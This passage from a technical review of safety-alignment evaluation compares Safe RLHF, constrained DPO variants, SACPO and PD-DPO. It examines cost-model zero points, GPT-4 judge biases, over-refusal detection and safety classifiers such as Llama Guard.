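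The difference in base models, Llama-2-7B for C-DPO and Alpaca-7B for Beaver-v1, is a more serious problem for the comparison. Before any preference training, the C-DPO starting model scored 1.78 for reward, 1.39 points above the finished Beaver-v1. That gap is more than half of C-DPO's lead at λ = 1. The better base may not explain all of it, because the starting model also answered many harmful requests, which the reward model was trained to score as helpful. The comparison lacks a score for Alpaca-7B on the same prompts, which would show how much each method changed its starting model's score.

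Comparing only average rewards also makes one model's wins look more consistent than they are. If the two models' scores on a prompt were independent and normally distributed, C-DPO at λ = 1 would score higher than Beaver-v1 on about 62% of prompts, and C-DPO at λ = 0.4 on about 68%. The models' scores on the same prompt are probably somewhat positively correlated, which would raise both percentages. Anyone with the raw answers could count the wins directly.

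### What the average cost hides

Liu and colleagues describe the cost of the λ = 1 model as marginally higher than Beaver-v1's. That seems fair for a gap of 2.17 points on a scale where scores for single answers vary by more than ten, but the share of unsafe answers suggests otherwise.

If the costs of a model's answers followed a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, the share above zero would be Φ(m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For C-DPO at λ = 0.4, this gives Φ(−0.035), or 49%. Real costs aren't normally distributed, because the cost model's training pushes safe and unsafe answers into two clusters. We can therefore also consider the opposite extreme, where every answer has a cost of either +k or −k. The mean and standard deviation then determine k and the share of unsafe answers, which is (1 + m/√(m² + s²))/2.

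| Model | Average cost | Share above zero, normal | Share above zero, two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 | −11.64 | 12.5% | 12% |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | −9.47 | 22% | 20% |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | −0.58 | 49% | 48% |

These shares are rough illustrations, not measured rates, and lopsided clusters would change them. Still, two very different shapes give almost the same shares. Under either shape, the λ = 1 model gives well over 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as Beaver-v1, and the model that Liu and colleagues call optimal gives an unsafe answer about half the time, compared with 71% for its starting model by the normal calculation.

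Liu and colleagues' examples are consistent with this, though a few selected answers can't confirm it. When asked how to smuggle goods across a border, the λ = 0.4 model gives the steps, while the λ = 1 model describes licences and customs clearance instead. Beaver-v1 also gives smuggling advice, despite having the lowest average cost.

Whether an average near the limit passes depends heavily on where the cost model puts its zero. Suppose another cost model scored every answer one point higher than the v1.0 model does. The λ = 0.4 model would then have an average cost of +0.42 and break the limit, while the other two would still pass easily, at −8.47 and −10.64. Yet the λ = 0.4 model's share of answers above zero would rise only from 49% to 51%, assuming normally distributed costs. One point is about a seventeenth of the standard deviation of that model's costs, and two cost models trained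 on different labels could easily differ by that much.

A re-scoring should therefore report the share of answers above zero alongside the average cost. It should also repeat the count with the threshold moved slightly in each direction, for example by a tenth of the spread in cost. If a method no longer passes or no longer leads after such a shift, its result depends more on where the cost model places zero than on the method.

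### How accurate the Beaver models are

Dai and colleagues tested each scoring model on human labels held out from its training.

| Accuracy on held-out labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, picks the more helpful answer | 78.13% | 75.73% | 77.32% | 73.95% |
| Cost model, picks the more harmful answer | 74.47% | 76.07% | 74.17% | 70.44% |
| Cost model, safe or unsafe | 95.62% | 84.54% | 85.88% | 85.83% |

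Each column uses different test data, so the lower figures for the unified models don't mean they are worse scorers. They had to score pairs from all three rounds. The figures may also be slightly too high, because Dai and colleagues chose among training runs by accuracy on a reserved test set.

The Beaver models' ranking accuracies, in the seventies, are not far below the maximum that disagreement between raters allows. Crowdworkers agreed with each other on 69.00% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.53% of safety comparisons. If each of two raters independently gives the "right" ranking with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Solving for p gives about 81% for helpfulness and 79% for safety, so even a perfect model would match a single rater's ranking only about 80% of the time. A larger model trained on the same comparisons could therefore gain a few points at most.

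*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that crowdworkers agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time, which by the same formula makes a single rater right about 90% of the time. The first-round cost model's accuracy is higher, at 95.62%, perhaps because quality control made the final labels more consistent than one rater's, or because the test answers closely resemble the training answers. Accuracy drops by about ten points in the second and third rounds, possibly because their prompts were deliberately difficult.

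The 78% accuracy also shows that the v1.0 reward scale is overconfident. If score gaps matched the probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model, a reward model with 78% accuracy would typically put answers one or two points apart. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, rewards have a standard deviation of about 6. Answers to the same prompt will differ by less than that, but probably still by more than one or two points. It is safer to use v1.0 rewards for order and relative size than to convert a lead into a probability that people would agree.

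Random errors matter little in an average over thousands of answers, but they distort its level and compress the differences between methods. If, for simplicity, we assume that the unified cost model mislabels 14% of safe answers and 14% of unsafe ones, two methods that truly give 5% and 15% unsafe answers would appear to give 18% and 25%. The gap would shrink from ten points to seven, but the order would stay the same.

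The ranking holds because the error rate was the same for both methods. If the safer method phrased its refusals in a way that the cost model wrongly flags 25% of the time, its apparent share of unsafe answers would rise to 28%, and it would look like the more harmful method. Comparing methods therefore requires checking whether the cost model makes more mistakes on one method's answers than on another's, which its overall accuracy doesn't show.

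### The charge of keyword sensitivity

A cost model that is sensitive to alarming words would make this kind of uneven error, since some models refuse in a few neutral words and others name the crime and explain why it is wrong. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that Safe RLHF's cost model has this flaw. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the answer says to call a locksmith. The cost model scores this answer 0.80 and counts it as unsafe. It also counts as unsafe an answer that refuses to help someone get into government databases and calls social engineering "dangerous and unethical".

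Pandit and colleagues' largest test used 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF test data. The cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers, but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. They also trained their own cost model, a safe-or-unsafe classifier, on the Safe RLHF training data, and it made only 30 mistakes in all.

In those results, the cost model flags nearly everything, which differs slightly from reacting to keywords. A keyword detector should also miss harmful answers that avoid the keywords, as Pandit and colleagues say, but the cost model missed none. Its total accuracy of 57.8% is also hard to reconcile with the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues report. When Liu and colleagues scored Beaver-v1 with the v1.0 cost model, most of its answers fell well below zero, whereas in another test by Pandit and colleagues the cost model rated only 94 of 1,000 Safe RLHF answers safe.

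Different prompts may explain part of this, but a shifted zero point would explain the pattern better. The shift could come from a different version of the cost model, a different threshold, or a missing part of the fixed text that Dai and colleagues wrap around each prompt. Anyone using a Beaver cost model should first check that it reaches roughly its published accuracy on their test data.

The second test used XSTest, a benchmark of 250 harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how do I kill a process?", and 200 harmful ones. Pandit and colleagues had cost models and people judge a Safe RLHF model's answers. People counted 221 correct responses to the harmless prompts and 179 correct refusals of the harmful ones. The Safe RLHF cost model's counts were 18 and 14. If the second count were the number of answers flagged as unsafe, a model that flags nearly everything would score close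 to 200. Both counts therefore probably record answers that the cost model passed as safe, 32 of 450 in total. This again fits a misplaced zero as well as keyword sensitivity, because the test doesn't separate answers with alarming words from answers without them.

Pandit and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such a cost model to classify safe answers as unsafe. Five answers to one prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels. They argue that the comparisons can therefore outweigh the labels and push a safe answer's cost above zero merely because it is less safe than another safe answer. In their example, the safer answer has a fixed cost of −0.9, and the other answer's cost ends up at about +0.1.

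This doesn't follow from the loss that Dai and colleagues wrote down. There, every comparison brings along the safety labels of both its answers, so labels multiply as fast as comparisons do. With C₁ for the safer answer's cost and C₂ for the other's, each comparison contributes

$$-\log\sigma(C_2 - C_1) - \log\sigma(-C_2)$$

to the part of the loss that depends on C₂. Setting the derivative to zero gives σ(C₂) = σ(C₁ − C₂), so C₂ = C₁/2. With C₁ at −0.9, the second answer settles at −0.45, on the safe side, however many comparisons there are. A second calculation in the paper finds a loss of 12.2 for a cost model that has already ordered two answers correctly. But it treats the first answer of the pair as the safe one, while in the Safe RLHF loss the first answer is the more harmful. With the order put right, the same two scores give a loss of about 0.44.

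Pandit and colleagues' better evidence comes from training. They trained policies with either cost model and either of two objectives, the Lagrangian one and their own, which applies a fixed penalty only when the average cost exceeds the limit. People then labelled the answers. With the Lagrangian objective, switching to the new cost model raised the share of safe answers from 64.0% to 75.3%. Switching to their own objective as well raised it to 93.6%. The test prompts came from the dataset built for the new cost model, so the test favours that model. Dai and colleagues had found the reverse in their own experiment, where a safety classifier's output worked much less well as a cost signal than their cost model.

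So uneven errors are still possible, but these tests don't establish that keywords cause them. An easy, direct test would be to score refusals that people have labelled safe, then score versions rewritten without the alarming words. If the originals get higher costs, the next step would be to count how often such words appear in each method's safe answers, because they can change the ranking only if their frequency differs between methods.

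### Choosing a replacement

A replacement for the Beaver models should be trained on different labels and preferably use a different base model. Dai and colleagues built all their scorers on LLaMA-7B. Ji and colleagues used Alpaca-7B to generate the answers in the first BeaverTails release, and those answers averaged about 61 words. A scorer trained on longer answers from several models would be a better check on methods that produce long answers.

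Differences in how reward models define helpfulness cause more trouble than inaccuracy does. The Beaver reward model favours compliance even with harmful requests, while many general reward models were trained on a single overall preference, which often favours refusal. If two methods swap ranks on harmful prompts when rescored with a general reward model, the cause may be the different definition rather than a flaw in the original scores. Scoring harmless and harmful prompts separately removes most of this confusion. Both kinds of reward model are meant to measure roughly the same thing on harmless prompts, so a reversal there deserves more weight.

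Reward-model leaderboards can help find candidates, but they aren't enough to choose one. Their scores average over test answers from many models, so a reward model can score well overall and still misjudge the two methods being compared. A high score on the safety questions may even count against a reward model if the benchmark gives credit for preferring refusals and the aim is to measure helpfulness alone.

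A replacement for the cost model needs a threshold that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. If it lacks one, a researcher can set it using a few hundred human-labelled answers that are kept out of the comparison. A second labelled sample, drawn from each method's own answers, then shows whether the model's error rate differs between methods. With 200 answers per method and an accuracy near 85%, the standard error of each method's accuracy is about 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect a difference like the one in the example above, but not a small difference.

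The cost model by Pandit and colleagues is one candidate. They retrained the top six layers of Llama-2-7B-chat on 2,500 answers labelled by their own team. Including the test portion, 550 of about 3,680 examples came from the Safe RLHF data. They also used a different labelling rule, under which any answer that could help someone do harm is unsafe, whatever the user's apparent intention. The model's main weakness is its small training set, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge.

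The CS-RLHF paper also scored two sets of answers to 1,000 prompts, one from a Safe RLHF model and one from a CS-RLHF model, with both cost models. This is close to the re-scoring that constrained DPO needs.

| Answers passed as safe, out of 1,000 | Safe RLHF cost model | CS-RLHF cost model |
|---|---|---|
| From the Safe RLHF model | 94 | 786 |
| From the CS-RLHF model | 230 | 898 |

The two cost models in the table give very different scores but rank the methods in the same order. CS-RLHF leads by 13.6 percentage points under the Safe RLHF cost model and by 11.2 under its own, so its lead can't be due to overlap with its own cost model. Re-scoring should therefore concentrate on order, because a cost model that rejects most safe answers can still rank two methods the same way as a more lenient one.

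However, CS-RLHF trains with PPO, so this comparison includes no constrained DPO variant. In the comparisons audited earlier, the reward and cost models all come from the Beaver family. The closest thing to re-scoring is Kim and colleagues' switch between the v1.0 and unified models, which are closely related. Pandit and colleagues compared CS-RLHF with SACPO and P-SACPO, but they used human raters.

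## Scoring again with a GPT-4 judge

Researchers usually check results from the Beaver models by scoring the answers again with GPT-4. It comes from a different company, and no constrained DPO variant in this comparison was trained on its scores, so its mistakes should be less closely tied to the training signals. But GPT-4 scores answers according to a written prompt, and the prompts in this literature mix helpfulness with safety. The GPT-4 evaluations in the SACPO and PD-DPO papers led to seemingly opposite conclusions about Safe RLHF.

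### From two answers to an Elo rating

Most papers follow the procedure of Dai and colleagues. Two models answer the same question, and GPT-4 sees the question and both answers, labelled Assistant A and Assistant B. It scores each answer twice, once under a helpfulness prompt and once under a harmlessness prompt.

The helpfulness prompt lists nine factors, including accuracy, completeness, depth, politeness and the use of reliable sources, and uses a scale from 1 to 10. The harmlessness prompt lists 14 kinds of harm and uses a scale from 0 to 10, where safe answers should score above 5 and unsafe ones below 5. Both prompts include an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers.

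Neither prompt separates helpfulness from harmlessness. Under the harmlessness prompt, the better answer is harmless and "follows the user's instructions", and an answer that already avoids every listed harm "has to try to bring more helpful information". The helpfulness prompt doesn't mention harm, so GPT-4 has to judge whether good instructions for a crime count as help, as they did for the crowdworkers who ranked answers for Safe RLHF.

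The harmlessness win rate can therefore rank a less safe model higher. Suppose the starting model gives unsafe answers to 50 of 100 red-team prompts (prompts written to provoke harmful answers). Model A is always safe but refuses curtly. It wins on the 50 prompts where the starting model was unsafe. On the other 50, both answers are safe and the more helpful one wins. A wins only 30% of these, so its overall win rate is 65%. Model B gives unsafe answers to 5 of the prompts that the starting model also failed, but its refusals offer useful alternatives and win on 70% of the prompts where both answers are safe. If the 5 prompts where both answers are unsafe count as ties, B scores 45 + 2.5 + 35 = 82.5%.

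A researcher who keeps the raw scores can partly correct for this by also counting how many of each model's answers scored below 5. That count is closer to a harmless ratio, but GPT-4 still scored each answer alongside another, which may have affected the score.

The share of prompts on which a model gets the higher score is its win rate, with ties usually counted as half a win. When there are several models, researchers often convert the win rates between all pairs into Elo ratings, a system from chess. On the usual scale, a model with rating $R_A$ beats one with rating $R_B$ with probability

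$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

The ratings use the Bradley-Terry model again, with scores multiplied by about 174. Dai and colleagues started every model at 1200, fitted the ratings, then shifted them to put Alpaca-7B at 1000. With GPT-4 as the judge, Beaver-v3 rated 245 points above Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 268 points above it for harmlessness. By the Bradley-Terry formula, it would beat Alpaca-7B on about 80% of prompts for helpfulness and 82% for harmlessness.

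Elo gives each model a single number, so it can't represent a case where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The gap between two models' ratings also depends partly on how each did against other models. The direct win rate between two methods is better evidence of whether one beats the other.

### SACPO against Beaver-v1

Wachi and colleagues tested helpfulness on 129 harmless prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday instructions for testing chat models, and safety on all 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF study. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of Alpaca-7B, the starting model.

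| Model | Helpfulness win rate | Safety win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v1 | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO on helpfulness only | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| DPO on safety only | 60.5% | 81.1% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.1 | 73.1% | 57.2% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.05 | 72.2% | 69.7% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 68.5% | 80.5% |
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.01 | 62.7% | 79.3% |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.25 | 79.8% | 54.5% |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.5 | 78.7% | 65.1% |
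| P-SACPO, q = 0.75 | 76.4% | 76.8% |

The SACPO rows in this table use DPO for helpfulness and then DPO for safety. Wachi and colleagues also tried the reverse order and two versions with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs of answers. KTO worked well for the helpfulness step but badly for the safety step, and all four models that used it for safety were less safe than Beaver-v1.

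Wachi and colleagues conclude that SACPO does better than Safe RLHF on both axes, which is true when its settings are well chosen. Of the 16 SACPO settings they report, 8 beat Beaver-v1 on both axes, one of them by only half a point on safety. P-SACPO does so only at q = 0.75. Testing SACPO only at β/λ = 0.1 would have shown a trade-off, with more helpfulness and less safety than Beaver-v1.

The choice of setting also affects how methods related to SACPO compare. Averaging the weights of the helpfulness-only and safety-only models gave 81.6% on helpfulness and 58.8% on safety at one mixing ratio, better on both than P-SACPO at q = 0.25. At its safest ratio, averaging gave 69.4% and 69.0%, well behind P-SACPO at q = 0.75.

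The published win rates come with a significance test, in which GPT-4 graded every answer three times. The standard deviation across gradings was at most 1.5 percentage points for every model but one. This shows that GPT-4 gives nearly the same verdict when asked again about the same answers. It doesn't show what would happen with other prompts, and 83 is not many. If we treat the win rates as independent, sampling error alone gives these leads over Beaver-v1:

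| Lead over Beaver-v1 | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| SACPO, β/λ = 0.025 | 8.9 points (standard error 6.0) | 11.3 points (6.7) |
| P-SACPO, q = 0.75 | 16.8 points (5.7) | 7.6 points (6.9) |

These standard errors are probably somewhat too large, because both models faced the same opponent on the same prompts. Even so, only P-SACPO's lead in helpfulness is clear. The other leads are about one to two standard errors, and they are also inflated by the choice among many settings. The raw verdicts would allow a better estimate of the standard errors, based on comparing the two models prompt by prompt.

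Two of the runs give a rough idea of how much the scores can vary for other reasons. In theory, the order of SACPO's two steps makes no difference, so training for helpfulness at β = 0.1 and then safety at 0.01 should match the reverse order with the same values. GPT-4 gave the first model 62.7% for helpfulness and 79.3% for safety, and the second 67.2% and 80.7%. (The paper's table prints 0.05 twice for the reverse order, and the last row is presumably 0.1.) So two models with the same theoretical target differ by 4.5 points in helpfulness, half of SACPO's lead over Beaver-v1 at β/λ = 0.025.

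All these numbers are for Beaver-v1, the first round of Safe RLHF. Wachi and colleagues tabulate win rates and Elo scores only for this round, whose training data match their own. They also trained SACPO from Llama 2 and from Pythia, another open model, but compared each of those versions only with the model it started from.

### PD-DPO against Beaver-v3

Du and colleagues tested PD-DPO against Beaver-v3 and the released SACPO and P-SACPO models, among others. They used prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF test set and from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions.

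On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, Beaver-v3 ranked first under the v1.0 reward and cost models. PD-DPO with λ at 2, 3 or 4 did about as well as P-SACPO and better than nearly all the other methods. The order was much the same when GPT-4 was the judge, using Dai and colleagues' prompts for both axes. Beaver-v3 again ranked first, PD-DPO with λ = 3 was comparable to P-SACPO, and both beat SACPO.

Du and colleagues accept that Beaver-v3 is better here and argue for PD-DPO because it needs less compute. Most of their experiments ran on a single GPU, while Safe RLHF needed eight. The agreement between evaluators makes their concession more credible. GPT-4 is unrelated to the models used to train Beaver-v3, whereas the v1.0 models are related to them and might have inflated its scores.

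The order was different on TruthfulQA, where PD-DPO led all the other models, including Beaver-v3. However, only the v1.0 models scored those answers. They are an odd choice for that benchmark, because a reward model trained on rankings of answers to mostly risky questions has had little training in distinguishing true answers from fluent false ones. A judge given the correct answers would be a better test. The change of leader isn't a reversal, because the same evaluator was scoring different answers.

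The scores for PD-DPO-adaLag, the version that adjusts λ with a model related to the v1.0 cost model, need checking before anyone uses them. According to the paper's text, it does significantly better than P-SACPO, but in the tables it scores much worse than plain PD-DPO on both axes, with the same scorers and test set. A higher harmlessness score here means a lower cost.

| Model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
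|---|---|---|
| PD-DPO, λ = 3 | 10.60 | 0.14 |
| PD-DPO-adaLag, as printed | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| PD-DPO-adaLag, columns swapped and signs reversed | 9.96 | 3.05 |

The last row is a guess at what went wrong. It assumes that someone recorded the reward with its sign flipped in the first column and the cost with its sign unchanged in the second. The model would then be almost as safe as plain PD-DPO and three points more helpful, which would fit the text. The table's other three thresholds also make sense under this reading, with safety falling and helpfulness rising as the limit loosens. But they show the same pattern as printed, so the pattern doesn't show which reading is right.

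Anyone with the code or the plotted scores could check this quickly. Until someone does, the adaLag numbers can't support a ranking in either direction. The earlier warning about noise in the choice of threshold applies whatever the check shows.

### Helpfulness scores that rise with safety

Du and colleagues found that models with higher harmlessness ratings from GPT-4 also tended to have higher helpfulness ratings, whereas plots of helpfulness against safety normally show a trade-off. They suggest that the PKU-SafeRLHF questions are safety-sensitive and that GPT-4 rates models as more helpful for being safer.

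Wachi and colleagues noticed the same thing in early experiments. GPT-4 rated Beaver-v2 and the model trained only for safety as more helpful than the researchers thought they were, so the team moved to separate prompt sets.

GPT-4's training probably contributes. OpenAI trained it to decline harmful requests, so it is likely to rate a refusal highly and detailed instructions for a crime poorly. The helpfulness prompt allows this, since it asks for politeness, professionalism and respect, and doesn't tell the judge to ignore safety.

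Some of the correlation may be real, though. One red-team prompt in the SACPO paper states that the crime rate of the poor is always high. Alpaca-7B's answer more or less agrees. SACPO's answer calls it a complex issue, explains how poverty and crime are related, and says that most of this depends on circumstances. The second answer is less prejudiced, more accurate and more complete, so a fair judge could prefer it for both helpfulness and safety. But if the prompt asks for bomb-making instructions, an answer that does what the user asked can't also be safe.

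The Beaver reward model, by contrast, tends to reward compliance, so its helpfulness scores on harmful prompts can differ from GPT-4's without either being wrong.

Separate prompt sets largely avoid the problem. On an everyday request such as planning a trip, the judge gives little extra credit for caution, so the trade-off reappears in the SACPO results. As β/λ decreases from 0.1 to 0.025, helpfulness falls from 73.1% to 68.5% while safety rises from 57.2% to 80.5%. The model trained only for safety still beats Alpaca-7B on 60.5% of harmless prompts, but it now trails the helpfulness-only model, which does so on 79.2%.

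The two prompt sets can miss over-refusal. Suppose a model answers everyday questions well but refuses any request that contains an alarming word. It would do well on the 129 harmless prompts, which don't test such requests, and on the 83 red-team prompts, where refusing is often right. A third set, such as the harmless prompts in XSTest, would reveal the over-refusal if the judge scored those answers for helpfulness.

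It also helps to state in the helpfulness prompt which definition of help applies. One version could have the judge score only how fully the answer does what the user asked, and another could have it score how useful a responsible expert would consider the answer. If two methods swap places between the versions, their ranking depends on the definition of help.

### Why the two papers disagree

Under GPT-4, SACPO beats Safe RLHF in the SACPO paper but loses to it in the PD-DPO paper. Both results can be right because the papers use different Safe RLHF models. The published numbers are consistent with SACPO ranking below one of these models, Beaver-v3, and above the other, Beaver-v1.

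The ratings of Dai and colleagues support this reading. Beaver-v3's 268-point gain in harmlessness corresponds to a win rate of about 82% over Alpaca-7B, while Wachi and colleagues measured 69.2% for Beaver-v1 and 80.5% for SACPO at β/λ = 0.025. The prompts for these safety comparisons seem to be largely the same, but the prompt templates differ slightly and the versions of GPT-4 may too, so the two-point gap between Beaver-v3 and SACPO isn't meaningful. Still, SACPO seems well ahead of Beaver-v1 on safety and roughly level with Beaver-v3.

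The round may not explain the whole disagreement. Wachi and colleagues write in their main text that their models do better than "those obtained by Safe RLHF", and the plural may include Beaver-v3. If it does, part of the disagreement must have another cause, most likely the helpfulness prompts. Du and colleagues measured helpfulness on safety-sensitive questions, where GPT-4 tends to reward caution. Beaver-v3 was trained under a cost limit of −3, so it is cautious by design and would gain on both helpfulness and safety. Its caution would not raise its scores on everyday prompts.

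That can't be the whole explanation either. Beaver-v3 also led on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts under the v1.0 reward model, which leans towards compliance. An evaluator that rewards caution and one that rewards compliance are unlikely to both favour Beaver-v3 for the same bad reason. Familiar questions may have helped it under both, because Safe RLHF used similar prompts in all three rounds. PD-DPO's lead on TruthfulQA is consistent with that.

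The comparison also depends on the settings used for each method. Du and colleagues compared the released SACPO model with β/λ = 0.025, which corresponds to λ = 4, against PD-DPO at λ = 3, and both settings are fairly cautious. When they cut PD-DPO's helpfulness data to 1%, about 270 pairs, its average reward fell only from 0.14 to −0.69, while its harmlessness score rose from 10.60 to 12.12. The helpfulness data therefore have little influence on the scores at λ = 3. If GPT-4 rates cautious answers higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, the best setting for this kind of test is the most cautious one that still gives sensible answers, and a method tuned to balance the two will look worse than it is.

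PD-DPO's lead over SACPO probably comes more from training settings than from the methods, whose losses are the same when both use DPO. PD-DPO trained with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 8 pairs, while SACPO used 2 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of at least 32 pairs. Over the same three passes through the same data, PD-DPO would make at least four times as many updates, each with a higher learning rate.

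The judge's output format also differed. Du and colleagues used prompts that had GPT-4 compare the answers first and give its scores at the end. Wachi and colleagues moved the scores to the first line, followed by the explanation, to make the output easier to process. Because a language model writes from left to right, GPT-4 gives the scores in their version before it has written any analysis. It is unknown whether this changes the ranking, but it could change close calls.

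One experiment could separate most of these causes. Beaver-v1, Beaver-v3, SACPO and P-SACPO can all be downloaded. Each could answer all 212 prompts from the SACPO paper, and one judge could compare all six pairs of models for helpfulness and harmlessness on every prompt, in both orders. That takes 6 × 212 × 2 × 2 = 5,088 judgments, and twice as many to test both output formats. If Beaver-v3 beats SACPO on the red-team prompts but loses to it in helpfulness on the everyday ones, the disagreement comes from the choice of prompts. If Beaver-v3 wins on both, the disagreement comes from Beaver's training round.

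### Order, length and family ties

The judging prompts include an instruction to ignore the order and length of the answers. This may help, but it isn't evidence that either bias is gone.

Order bias can be large when two answers are close in quality. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 judge pairs of similar answers in both orders. It kept its verdict in 65% of cases, favoured whichever answer came first in 30%, and favoured whichever came second in 5%. If the stable verdicts split evenly between two equally good models, the model always shown first would win 32.5 + 30 = 62.5% of the time.

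The remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, counting a win if the verdict holds and a tie otherwise. Wachi and colleagues do not report doing this. Their main comparison is partly protected if Alpaca-7B always held the same position, because the order then either helped every method or hurt every method. The size of the effect could still differ, because order mostly affects close contests and some methods may have more of those than others. A direct comparison between two methods lacks this protection.

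Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer is sometimes better. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked the same model for shorter or longer answers and found that its win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdict from the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length difference to zero gives an estimate of the win rate for answers of equal length. With this correction, the win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

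The models in this comparison may well differ in length. In the example about poverty and crime, Beaver-v1 answers in 43 words, Beaver-v3 in about 85 and SACPO at β/λ = 0.01 in about 100. One example can't establish a pattern, but average length is easy to compute for every method. A simple version of the correction for two methods A and B is

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{1 - P(A \text{ wins})} = \theta + \gamma\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)$$

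where $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their answers to a prompt. The coefficient γ captures the judge's taste for length, and θ is A's advantage at equal length. If θ is close to zero while the raw win rate is 60%, A's lead comes with its extra words. This isn't proof that the lead is false, because the extra words may contain useful content. The correction also works poorly if one method's answers are nearly always longer, since the data then contain almost no pairs of equal length.

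Self-preference is less of a worry here than bias from answer order or length, because neither GPT-4 nor a closely related model is being compared. It would become a problem if a new method were trained on answers that GPT-4 had written or corrected and its Safe RLHF baseline were not. The obvious check would then be to score again with a judge from another developer, and it would be worth reading each case where the two judges disagree.

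### When the judge itself changes

OpenAI has released several different models under the name "GPT-4". Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* and found that the share of sensitive questions GPT-4 answered directly fell from 21% to 5%. A model that has become more reluctant to answer such questions may well also have become more favourable to refusals when judging, though answering and judging are different tasks. Two papers that name their judge only as GPT-4 could therefore have used versions that judge safety differently.

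Newer models have begun to replace GPT-4 as the judge. Du and colleagues used only GPT-4, while Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.1 as well. A newer judge may follow the instructions more closely and make fewer factual mistakes, but it also applies its own standard for acceptable refusals. Earlier measurements of GPT-4's order and length bias don't carry over to it, so researchers have to repeat them, which takes only a few hundred pairs.

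The new judge should score every answer from the original comparison, in both orders, so that the researcher can count how many verdicts flip. If the answers are new too, the researcher can't tell whether a different result comes from the judge or from the sampling. Some flips are noise, so the old judge should also grade a sample again. If it changes 4% of its own verdicts and the new judge changes 20%, most of the difference comes from the new judge's standards. The flips can reverse the ranking only if more of them favour one method than the other.

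Developers eventually retire old judge models, and then nobody can grade the sample again with the same judge. Publishing the answers, the full prompt, the dated model version and the raw scores at least lets others compare a new judge's scores with the old ones. With an open-weight judge, anyone who has saved a copy can run the same model years later. It may be a weaker judge, so it makes sense to use it as a fixed reference alongside the best current model.

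## Scoring again with safety classifiers

GPT-4's harmlessness scores partly reward helpfulness, and its helpfulness scores partly reward caution. A safety classifier avoids the first problem because it scores only safety. It is also cheap to run, and anyone can download a well-known one and keep a fixed copy. But researchers have rarely, if ever, used one to compare a constrained DPO variant with Safe RLHF. Four papers from 2026 used other evaluators, even though there was good reason to use a classifier for this comparison.

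### From a list of harms to a label

Llama Guard is a language model that Meta fine-tuned for classification. Its input contains an instruction, a list of harm categories and the conversation to check, which here is one prompt and one answer. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, for an unsafe answer, adds the codes of the categories that apply. The probability of "unsafe" as the first word can also serve as a numeric score, to which users can apply a threshold. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) introduced the first version in *Llama Guard*, training it from Llama 2-7B on about 14,000 prompts and answers.

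The PKU-Alignment group trained a similar classifier on BeaverTails. Ji and colleagues argue that a classifier has to judge the question and answer together, whereas older moderation tools scored each utterance separately. A reply like "Yes, that would work" is harmless or dangerous depending on the question. Their annotators would also label a hostile question and a calming answer as a safe pair.

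A cost model's score should rise with the severity of the harm, because the model is trained partly on rankings of which answer is more harmful. A safety classifier's score is the estimated probability that an answer is unsafe. The classifier might therefore give a plain insult 0.99 and an ambiguous answer about explosives 0.6, though the second could do far more damage.

A classifier's count of unsafe answers ignores how harmful each one is, which can affect rankings. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, method A gives ten crude insults and method B gives six usable plans for violent crimes. A perfect classifier would score B as safer, with 99.4% safe answers against 99.0% for A, while a good cost model could well favour A. With an average cost, though, very safe answers can offset unsafe ones, which can't happen with a classifier's count.

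### Whose list of harms

The first Llama Guard had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Llama Guard 3, from 2024, and the PKU data each have 14 categories, but the two lists differ.

| PKU categories | Nearest in Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|
| Violence; terrorism and organised crime; animal abuse; child abuse | Violent crimes; child sexual exploitation |
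| Financial and property crime; drugs, weapons and banned substances | Non-violent crimes; indiscriminate weapons |
| Hate speech; discrimination and stereotypes | Hate |
| Privacy violation | Privacy |
| Self-harm | Suicide and self-harm |
| Sexually explicit content | Sexual content; sex-related crimes |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | Partly specialised advice and elections |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | None |
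| Controversial topics and politics | None, except false claims about elections |
| None | Defamation; intellectual property; code interpreter abuse |

Suppose a user asks for excuses to hide an affair, and the answer offers three believable ones. Under the PKU rules, the answer probably counts as non-violent unethical behaviour and is therefore unsafe. Llama Guard 3 has no category for lying to a spouse, so it should classify the same answer as safe.

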